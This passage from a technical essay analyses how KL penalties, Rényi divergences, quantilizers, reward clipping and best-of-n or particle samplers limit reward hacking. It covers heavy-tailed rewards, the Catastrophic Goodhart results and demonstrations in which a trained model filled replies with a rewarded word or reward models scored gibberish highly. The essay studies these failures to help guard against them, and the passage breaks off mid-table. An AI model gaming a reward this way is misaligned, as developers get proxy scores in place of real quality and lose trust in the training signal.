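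Sampling only from A has a KL divergence from P₀ of ln(1/P₀(A)), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. A KL limit at or above this value therefore allows A to happen every time. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) finds the same threshold in its bounds.

### Weighing large ratios more heavily

The *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1 uses a power of the density ratio d instead of its logarithm:

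D_α(P‖P₀) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E₀[d^α].

A higher order α gives more weight to large ratios. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) states that D_α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and equals ln M at infinite order. At order 2, D_α is the logarithm of coverage. In *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, Pichler and Schlotter (2018) prove that D_α never decreases as α increases. They also show that D_α equals ln(1/q) at every order for a distribution that multiplies a fraction q of the base by 1/q and drops the rest. A quantilizer is such a distribution, so its worst-case ratio is the exponential of its KL divergence.

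The probability of A is the base average of d over the outputs in A. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds it by (E₀[d^α])^(1/α) · P₀(A)^(1−1/α), or

P(A) ≤ (exp(D_α) · P₀(A))^(1−1/α).

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves an equivalent form of the inequality. At infinite order, the bound becomes the familiar M · P₀(A). The inequality can't be improved in general because, as *Information-theoretic applications of the logarithmic probability comparison bound* (2014) points out, sampling only from A makes both sides equal to 1.

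For a tilt, E₀[d^α] is the normalizer at strength αβ divided by the α-th power of the normalizer at strength β. The Rényi divergence is therefore finite exactly when a tilt α times as strong still exists. With the standard normal reward it equals αβ²/2, or 2α at β = 2:

| Order α | Rényi divergence | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.74% |
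| 2.63 | 5.3 | 0.50% |
| 5 | 10 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 20 | None (above 100%) |

The best upper bound, 0.50%, is close to the true 0.3% and far below the 19.5% from the KL divergence. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains why intermediate orders give the tightest bounds. Lowering the order reduces the divergence, but it also reduces the exponent, which raises the bound. Dupuis and colleagues give a rule for the best order. For a tilt, this is the order α at which the tilt of strength αβ has a KL divergence of ln(1/P₀(A)).

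At a fixed order, the ceiling on an event's probability is proportional to a power of its base probability. At order 2, making an event a million times rarer lowers its ceiling a thousandfold. For the exponential reward with β = 0.5, the Rényi divergence is finite only below order 2, because order 2 would require a tilt of strength 1, which doesn't exist. The best of these orders gives a one-in-a-million event a ceiling of 0.35%, compared with its true probability of 0.1%. In general, orders below 1/β allow exponents approaching 1 − β, the exponent in the true probability p^(1−β).

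The Rényi divergence is hard to determine. A developer can estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio over samples from the new model, but the best ceiling in the table requires the base average of exp(5.26r). That average comes mostly from scores around 5.26, which the base exceeds only about once in 14 million draws. In practice the developer has to assume a shape for the tail, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that assumption is.

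### Which costs a KL limit controls

For a hidden cost c, set f = λc in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and divide by λ:

E_P[c] ≤ (KL + ln E₀[exp(λc)]) / λ, for every λ > 0.

A KL limit therefore controls a cost if the base average of exp(λc) is bounded for some λ, and it is a poor guide to costs with rare extremes. A quantilizer needs only a bound on the average of c itself. The table compares four harms that all average 1 under the base:

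| Harm under the base | Largest average if no ratio exceeds 7.4 | Largest average if the KL divergence is at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 unit | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential distribution with mean 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 100 units, once in 100 outputs | 7.4 | 58 |
| A million units, once in a million outputs | 7.4 | 179,000 |

The two limits offer similar protection against a harm spread over many outputs, but the KL limit allows about 24,000 times as much harm as the other in the case of the one-in-a-million disaster.

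Rényi divergences again lie in between. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves a version for any non-negative cost c, provided that c raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite base average. At order α = 2 the power is 2, as in the earlier bound from coverage. As α rises, the power approaches 1, so the requirement approaches the quantilizer's.

The exponential example shows that this requirement can exactly separate costs with finite tilted averages from those with infinite ones. With β = 0.5, the order must be below 2, so the power must be above 2. The cost exp(0.4r) passes because raising it to the power 2.1 gives exp(0.84r), which has a finite base average. The average of exp(0.4r) itself rises from 1.67 under the base to 5 under the tilt. The cost exp(0.6r) fails because raising it to any power above 2 gives an infinite base average, and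 its tilted average is also infinite.

The same inequality limits how much proxy reward any method can gain. Mroueh considers *sub-Gaussian* rewards, whose exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For these, ln E₀[exp(λ(r − mean))] is at most λ²σ²/2, and choosing the best λ gives

E_P[r] − E₀[r] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 2, the average reward can rise by at most 2, and tilting a normally distributed reward reaches this limit. Earlier experiments found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, during both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Mroueh's result explains why no algorithm could beat this square-root growth when the reward is sub-Gaussian. If the hidden cost is also sub-Gaussian, its average obeys the same limit with its own σ.

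Mroueh adds that a base model whose rewards have heavier, exponential-like tails would raise the ceiling by a term proportional to the KL divergence. For the exponential reward at β = 0.5, this ceiling is 1.09 and the actual gain is 1. But heavier tails also let the tilt raise an event's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million at a KL divergence of only 0.31.

### The adversary that tilting answers

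Quantilizers are the best response to an adversary who can spread hidden harm over outputs in any way that keeps its average under the base distribution within a limit. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes a different adversary, to which tilting is the best response.

The developer picks a rule P, and the adversary then lowers the value of each output x from r(x) to r(x) − Δ(x). The only restriction is that E₀[exp(βΔ)] can't exceed 1. Setting f = βΔ in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that

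E_P[r − Δ] ≥ E_P[r] − (1/β) · KL(P‖P₀).

The right-hand side is the KL-penalized objective, so the tilted distribution has the best guarantee. The adversary can limit the developer to exactly this value by choosing Δ(x) = (1/β) · ln d(x), which lowers the value of outputs that the rule has made more likely and raises the value of the others.

In the five-reply example with β = 1, the worst-case adversary changes the value of every reply to 1.62. It lowers the harsh reply from 4 and the calm rewrite from 3, and raises the vague answer from 0. Since all five replies are then worth the same, the developer gains nothing by switching to another rule. The shared value is the tilted distribution's objective, given in the first section.

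This adversary has to offset its harms with hidden benefits, since any Δ that is never negative and sometimes positive pushes the average of exp(βΔ) above 1. To allow for purely harmful costs, one can raise the limit from 1 to some larger K. The guarantee then falls by (ln K)/β for every rule, so the tilt still maximizes it. (When K is small, banning hidden benefits weakens the adversary further, and tilting may not be exactly the best reply.)

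The tilt's adversary is much weaker than the quantilizer's. With β = 1 and K = 2, Jensen's inequality implies that every cost the tilt's adversary can choose has a base average of at most ln 2 = 0.69. On an output with a base probability of one in a million, it can place a cost of at most ln(1 + 10⁶) = 13.8. The quantilizer's adversary, limited only by a base average of 0.69, can place a cost of 693,000 on the same output.

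A developer who relies on tilting for robustness is therefore making a strong assumption about how improbable disasters are. With K = 2 and β = 1, a harm worth 10 points of reward must have a base probability below about one in 22,000, and at β = 2, below one in 485 million. Brekelmans and colleagues note that a weaker KL penalty, and so a larger β, generally protects against a smaller set of changes to the reward.

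The existence of such an adversary is a weak argument for tilting by itself, because almost any penalty is the best reply to some adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues derive one for each penalty in a broad family. The case for tilting depends on whether the harms that worry the developer fit the adversary's budget. A chatbot's small lapses in tone may well fit. A rare reply that helps someone build a weapon probably doesn't, because its harm is far out of proportion to any difference in score.

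### Two risk measures from finance

Banks and insurers face a similar problem when they know how losses are distributed under their own model but suspect the model is wrong. Two of their standard risk measures match the two limits.

*Conditional value at risk*, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. Pichler and Schlotter define it as the largest expected loss under any distribution whose density ratio to the model stays below a cap. With a cap of 1/q, the worst such distribution samples from the costliest fraction q of outcomes, so it is a quantilizer that ranks outcomes by harm. This gives a sharper form of the quantilizer's guarantee:

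E_P[c] ≤ average of c over the costliest fraction q of the base ≤ E₀[c]/q.

The last two quantities are equal when the most harmful fraction q contains all of the harm, as in the last two rows of the table of harms.

*Entropic value at risk* replaces the ratio cap with a KL limit of ln(1/q). Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, credits it to Amir Ahmadi-Javid. It equals the Donsker–Varadhan bound with the best choice of λ. Every distribution that satisfies the ratio cap also satisfies the KL limit, so entropic value at risk is always at least as large as conditional value at risk. The table of harms shows both measures for q = 0.135, with conditional value at risk on the left.

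A bank can estimate either measure from a known distribution of losses, but a developer doesn't know the distribution of a hidden cost. For the developer, whether the average cost bounds a measure matters more than the measure's size. Conditional value at risk is at most 1/q times the average cost, whatever the distribution. Entropic value at risk has no such bound, because it grows without limit as the same average cost is concentrated on rarer outputs.

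Pichler and Schlotter use Rényi divergence to define measures that lie between the ratio cap and the KL limit. If the divergence of order 2 is at most ln(1/q), the expected cost is at most √(E₀[c²]/q). For the million-unit disaster and q = 0.135, this bound is about 2,700 units, compared with 7.4 under the ratio cap and 179,000 under the KL limit.

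## Heavy-tailed rewards

If the base distribution's rewards are heavy-tailed, no tilted distribution exists for any β above zero. Outputs that score above t contribute at least exp(βt) · P₀(r > t) to the normalizer Z. With a heavy tail, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so this product grows without limit as t rises, however small β is. Z is therefore infinite, and M is undefined. Derivations of the tilted distribution have to rule this case out. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) does so by assuming that Z is finite.

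A developer can easily miss the problem, because every finite sample gives a finite estimate of Z. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, a power law with an average of 1.5. In a thousand samples the highest reward is typically about 11, and the estimate of Z at β = 1 is around 100. In a million samples the highest reward is typically about 113, and the estimate is around 10⁴³.

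### High average reward at almost no KL divergence

The KL-penalized objective is still well defined for other distributions, but it has no maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the stronger result that if the base reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some distribution within the limit has an average reward above that level. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

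Their construction takes a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. It raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t and shrinks the probability of everything else, keeping the proportions within each group. The outputs above the threshold then add at least c to the average. As t grows, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P₀(r > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. For the power-law reward and c = 10, the numbers are as follows:

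| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | Average proxy reward | KL divergence | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

The average stays at eleven times the base's while the KL divergence goes to zero and M grows without bound. A larger c gives a higher average. With c = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the average is about 1,500 and the KL divergence is 0.03.

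With an exponential reward, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the negative logarithm of that chance is exactly t. The KL divergence then tends to c, so each extra unit of average reward requires one unit of KL divergence, whereas with a heavy tail the required divergence falls to zero.

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into a true value V and an error X. If V is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in the previous section implies that its average is no higher than the base's in the limit as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value doesn't improve.

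"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not necessarily that it does damage, but the damage can be large if the harms are extreme too. Suppose every output with a reward above 1,000 does a million units of harm. The average harm is then 0.001 units under the base distribution, 10,000 under the distribution in the table's second row, and at most 0.01 under a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

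### The same result for a language model

A language model chooses one token at a time, so the theorem needs an extra step. Kwa and colleagues use the facts that adding a token to a reply has only one possible outcome and that the reward depends only on the finished reply. They multiply the probability of each whole reply by a factor that depends only on its reward. Replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reply distributions equals the KL divergence between the reward distributions. Each token's new probability is its conditional probability under the new reply distribution, given the text so far. A reply's KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so the penalty is just as small when measured token by token.

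The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Other policies also score highly, and the authors think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which leaves room for the true value to rise. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target. Once the reward is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it with little extra KL divergence, while good ordinary replies use up KL divergence and add little reward.

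In a demonstration, researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model toward a KL target of 0.5. They used an existing reward model to represent the true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to form the proxy reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its replies consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The demonstration shows that this failure can occur in RLHF, but not how often it does, because the researchers built in the flaw and left rewards unclipped.

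A policy that nearly always behaves like the base is hard to detect from its outputs. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post about the same theorems, objected that the policy must receive extreme rewards during training to learn from them, so developers could spot them as outliers. An author conceded that detection was "difficult" rather than "impossible". The objection seems right for current training with logged rewards, if someone checks the outliers.

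### Light tails help if the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove, however, that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true value of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The proof is short because V and X are independent. The tilting weight exp(β(V + X)) is the product of exp(βV) and exp(βX), so V ends up with the distribution it would have if the developer had tilted by V alone. For example, if both are standard normal, tilting with β = 2 raises the average proxy reward by 4, and half of that increase is true value. The theorem requires the tilt to exist at every β, so it covers normal tails but not exponential ones, for which the tilt stops existing at a finite β.

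The independence assumption is hard to weaken. In a counterexample from the paper, V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from the noisy middle region, so V can't rise above 1 on average. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within that region a high score still favors a higher V.)

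In practice, reward models' errors depend on answer quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones.

That pattern can make selection fail even with normal tails. Suppose half the base's answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Tilting with β = 1 raises the share of correct answers to 59%, but β = 3 cuts it to 7%. Kwa and colleagues say this kind of dependence probably explains why earlier experiments found that too much optimization reduced true quality, even though the reward models appeared light-tailed.

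### Bounding harm is different from gaining value

A quantilizer's 1/q harm bound holds however heavy the tail is, but it doesn't guarantee good outputs. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value, is *subexponential* (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises.

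For a worked example, let the true value be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1:

| Score threshold | q | Average true value | Largest growth in expected harm, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.58 | 843 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.51 | 985,000 |

A score above 100 requires an error above 99 if the true value is 1 and above 100 if it is 0. Under a power law, errors this large are almost equally likely in the two cases, so the score provides almost no evidence about the true value. Below q = 0.56, making q smaller loosens the harm bound and reduces the benefit. The LessWrong post notes that capping how much likelier any action can become, as quantilizers do, still gives positive true value under heavy-tailed error. The table shows this gain for a fixed cap, but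 the gain disappears as the developer loosens the cap.

With a normal error instead, the average true value in this example approaches 1 as the threshold t rises. It stays at 0.73 if the error is exponential, because an error above t − 1 is then always e times as likely as one above t. The paper's positive theorem about thresholds therefore requires the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential.

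Simulations drew up to 65,536 outputs and selected the one with the highest proxy reward. With normal errors, the selected output's true value kept rising with the number of draws. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise traces the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example of the strong kind. In the example, the true value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and low-value outputs tend to have the largest errors. If the errors follow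 the same 1/x³ law, keeping only outputs that score above 100 reduces the average true value to about one millionth.

Surprisingly, the true value in the example falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A lighter tail makes a given large error rarer, so an output with one is more likely to have very low value. So the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much damage selection does.

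### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with about seven billion. They gave both models 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 2 7B-chat generated.

The Pythia scores on random text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier, but its scores on generated text looked approximately normal. The test on generated text matters most, because a chatbot is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens. However, these tests measured the total reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

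Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.4. Under the tilting formula, β would have to be around 700 for the higher score to offset such a low probability. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

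Later measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of several partial answers and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that the scores of every reward model it tested leaned toward high values, which is compatible with either kind of tail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the scores of 8,192 responses to a single prompt need not be normally distributed.

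Optimization can nevertheless find text with extreme scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 44 on average, compared with 17 for good answers. How much this matters for a tilted model depends on how improbable the gibberish is under the base model.

A chatbot with a length limit can write only finitely many replies, so its reward is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The tilted distribution still exists for such a reward, but its behavior depends on the most extreme scores the model can reach.

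Some work on bounded rewards uses the term differently. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index from how densely scores between 0 and 1 cluster near 1. A higher value of this index means more of the base distribution lies near 1, which makes a tilt safer. At β = 100, raising the index from 1 to 2 lowers M from 100 to about 11.

### Clipping and squashing the reward

The simplest remedy is to clip the reward, replacing every score above some ceiling with the ceiling itself. The tilt then exists for every β, and M is finite and at most exp(βR). For the power-law reward and β = 1, the choice of ceiling has a large effect:

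| Ceiling | Base probability of reaching it | Tilted probability of reaching it | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 15% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 18% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 56% | 563 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 84% | 6,700 |

A ceiling on the score gives little protection if it is far above the ordinary scores. A low ceiling gives a good bound, but all the outputs that reach it get the same score, so the tilt no longer favors the best of them.

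That loss matters little if the extreme scores are mostly errors. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. For example, a trade that earns 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise loses about 9 units on average, but clipping its rewards to between −1 and 1 turns that into an average gain of 0.98.

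A developer can avoid that mistake by clipping only the gains, which is enough to keep M finite, but the agent would still undervalue rare large profits.

Squashing replaces the hard ceiling with a smooth curve that levels off. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, much as a tenfold heavier KL penalty did. Sigmoid-like curves worked best when centered to be steepest at the start of training. A curve that rose late and then flattened abruptly led to reward hacking later in training, so an upper limit was not enough by itself.

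Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, go further and replace each score with its *quantile*, the fraction of base outputs that score no higher. If scores are continuous, their quantiles are evenly spread whatever the original tail, as in the section on bounded rewards, so Z is known exactly and M is close to β for strong tilts. They wanted to avoid estimating Z from samples, because even with a standard normal reward, a usable estimate at β = 10 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

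Like a quantilizer, the method ignores how much better one output is than another. In the paper's tests, this did little harm. On programming problems, the trained model passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before training. On chat benchmarks, the method did best with one base model and about as well as the other methods with another. The best chat models it produced were trained on quantiles estimated from one or three reference replies, and an estimate from a single reply can only be 0 or 1. The results therefore suggest that developers can discard the size of the scores without losing quality, but the experiments don't test the exact value of M.

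### Changing the penalty instead

A developer who wants to keep the original scores can penalize large density ratios more heavily. In the construction with c = 10, coverage (the average density ratio under the new distribution) is about 100·t, which grows without limit as the KL divergence approaches zero. A cap on coverage therefore rules out the construction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best distribution under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α > 1. Its density ratio is zero below some threshold s, and above it is proportional to

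(r(x) − s)^(1/(α−1)).

At order 2, this rule is linear, as it is under the chi-squared penalty. As the order α rises, the exponent approaches zero and the rule approaches a quantilizer. An optimum exists if the reward raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average under the base distribution. The power-law reward meets this condition at order 2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases with θ below 1.

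M remains infinite at every finite order if the reward has no upper limit. For the power-law reward at order 2 with s = 2, the average reward is 6, and a reward above 100, a one-in-a-million event, becomes about 1,200 times more likely. A quantilizer with the same average reward makes no outcome more than 64 times more likely.

To test the penalties, Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which kept their signs and ranking but made the tail much heavier. They trained a small language model on these scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they rose and leveled off. The penalty weight was the same throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger, which may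 explain part of their advantage.

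## Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and particle samplers

Computing the exact tilted distribution of a language model is impractical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation. A developer who doesn't want to train the model can instead draw a finite number of replies and pick one. This sampler can only return a reply that it drew, a limit that the exact tilt lacks.

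### Best-of-n multiplies no probability by more than n

Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Let u be an output's quantile, the fraction of base outputs that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the returned output has a quantile of at most u only when all n draws do. That happens with probability uⁿ, compared with u for a single draw from the base. The density ratio is the derivative of uⁿ:

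P(x)/P₀(x) = n · u^(n−1).

The ratio is largest at the top, where u = 1, so M = n.

The cap M ≤ n holds for every rule that returns one of its n draws, however it scores them or breaks ties. This follows from the earlier argument about a maximizer that picks from a list of fresh samples.

In the example of the man with the angry message, best-of-10 sends the harsh reply 9.6% of the time and has an average proxy reward of 2.72. With a cap of 10, the average reward is 3.10 for the quantilizer and 2.20 for the exponential tilt.

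The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that later proofs showed it is an upper bound, with equality for continuous scores. With continuous scores, ln M exceeds the KL divergence by less than 1, so the KL divergence determines M to within a factor of e. Best-of-19 has a KL divergence of about 2 and caps the density ratio at 19, whereas exponentially tilting a normally distributed reward to the same KL divergence leaves the ratio unbounded.

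### Soft best-of-n has two caps

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(β r). At β = 0 it returns a random draw, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. By symmetry, the probability of returning x is n times the probability that the first draw is x and the rule picks the first draw. This gives the exact formula in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, here written with the inverse temperature β:

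P(x)/P₀(x) = E[ n · exp(β r(x)) / (exp(β r(x)) + Σ exp(β r(Xᵢ))) ],

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 draws Xᵢ.

The other draws only add to the denominator, so the ratio is at most n. If the scores have a range R, each of the other terms is also at least exp(−βR) times exp(β r(x)), and so

M ≤ n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−βR)) ≤ min(n, exp(βR)).

The middle expression comes from a proof by Aminian and colleagues, who use it to bound the KL divergence. If rewards are unbounded, exp(βR) is infinite, but the cap of n still holds.

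In the earlier example of evenly spread scores and a one-in-a-million glitch that scores 3, the exact tilt with β = 5 returns the glitch about 10% of the time. Soft best-of-n with 32 draws returns it at most 32 times in a million, even if the glitch's score is infinite. Without the glitch, the average proxy reward is 0.80 for soft best-of-n and 0.81 for the exact tilt.

The cap also holds for heavy-tailed rewards, for which the exact tilt doesn't exist. If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, best-of-32 raises the average reward from 1.5 under the base to about 4.3. It makes no output more than 32 times as likely as it is under the base.

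### More draws bring back the tilt's weakness

As n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the exact tilt. But a rule that returns one of n draws can't match a distribution whose M is 100,000 until n is at least 100,000. For the glitch, the convergence looks like this:

| Number of draws | Limit on the glitch's share, n × 10⁻⁶ | Actual share, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0032% | 0.0032% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.099% |
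| 10,000 | 1% | 0.91% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exact tilt | None | 10.0% |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that about M draws are enough to get most of the tilt's reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampler's average falls short of the tilt's by a fraction of at most

(M − 1) / (M − 1 + n).

With evenly spread scores, β = 5 and no glitch, M is 5.03. The theorem limits the shortfall to 11% with 32 draws and 1% with 400. The actual shortfall with 32 draws is about 1%, so the bound is loose here.

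Matching the whole distribution can take more draws than matching the average. The paper bounds the KL divergence of the tilt from the sampler's distribution by ln(1 + (C − 1)/n), where C is the tilt's coverage. It also shows that no bound can shrink faster than 1/n in general. If rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes sinh²(β/2)/n. Keeping it below 0.1 takes about 366 draws at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10.

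Choosing the number of draws, n, is therefore a decision about safety as well as compute. Raising n from 32 to 10,000 at β = 5 increases average reward on ordinary outputs by less than 1%, but raises the upper bound on hidden harm about 300-fold.

As with Carey's imitation networks, a model that a developer trains to imitate best-of-n doesn't inherit the cap.

### Particle samplers compound the cap

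A *particle sampler* selects among unfinished replies. It keeps N partial replies, called particles, and has the base model extend each by one piece, such as a sentence or a reasoning step. It then resamples by drawing N particles with replacement from the current ones, each with probability proportional to exp(β × the latest change in score). Particles whose scores rose more therefore tend to be copied more often. After T rounds, the sampler returns one of the remaining particles at random. Khalaf and colleagues compare a method of this kind for reasoning models to soft best-of-n over reasoning steps.

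To find its cap, take a reply x made of T pieces and follow the expected share of particles that carry its first t pieces. Extending the particles multiplies this share by the base probability of the next piece. Resampling then multiplies it by at most N, because a piece that any particle carries has a share of at least 1/N, and no share can exceed 1. Resampling also multiplies it by at most exp(βRₜ), where Rₜ is the range of the score changes in round t. Multiplying the factors over all T rounds gives

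M ≤ min(N, exp(βR₁)) × … × min(N, exp(βR_T)) ≤ N^T.

With 32 particles and four rounds, N^T is about a million. Suppose a faulty reply with a base probability of one in a million consists of four pieces, each with a probability of 3.2% given the pieces before it. Suppose also that each piece raises the score so much that if one particle draws it, resampling replaces all the others with copies of that particle. In each round, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 32 particles draws the next piece. The sampler therefore returns the faulty reply about 17% of the time, while best-of-32 returns it at most 32 times in a million.

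How close a real sampler comes to this worst case depends on when the scores change. If the judge scores only finished replies, no selection happens in the first three rounds and the cap is N. If the score changes a little in every round and the ranges of these changes add up to R, the cap is at most exp(βR), as for the exact tilt.

The compounding also makes early selection effective. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies sequences of independent symbols whose reward is the average of the symbols' scores. Tilting each symbol gives the same distribution as tilting the whole sequence once β is adjusted for the length, but with a finite number of draws, selecting each symbol and selecting whole sequences give different distributions.

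For example, let each of 20 symbols be good with probability one half, and use four draws. Choosing the best of four whole sequences gives about 12.3 good symbols on average. Choosing the best of four at every position gives 18.75, for the same number of symbols drawn. But the sequence of 20 good symbols becomes about 288,000 times likelier, while choosing among whole sequences makes it at most four times likelier. If the judge has misjudged that sequence, the more effective method is far more dangerous. (The paper stresses that real text is neither independent from token to token nor likely to have an additive reward.)

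### Tilting by rank

Best-of-n is an exponential tilt of ln u, where u is the reward's quantile under the base distribution. Tilting ln u with strength n − 1 gives weights of u^(n−1), the same as best-of-n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards, best-of-n coincides with an exponential tilt of the reward itself exactly when the reward equals a constant plus a multiple of ln u.

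The power doesn't have to be a whole number. Give each output a weight of u^λ for any λ ≥ 0. The average of u^λ under the base is 1/(λ + 1), so the density ratio is (λ + 1) · u^λ and

M = λ + 1.

This holds for any reward units and however heavy the reward's tail is. A power of 0.5 gives a cap of 1.5, which is lower than best-of-2's cap of 2. Rejection sampling here keeps each draw with probability u^λ and takes λ + 1 draws on average, but the developer has to estimate the quantiles from base samples.

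Khalaf and colleagues' *best-of-Poisson* sampler adjusts the strength of selection without estimating quantiles. It runs best-of-n with a random number of draws, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Its density ratio is (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)), which reaches its maximum of μ + 1 at u = 1. This maximum equals the average number of draws, although a single run may use many more.

With evenly spread scores and a cap of 10, the rules compare as follows:

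| Rule | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
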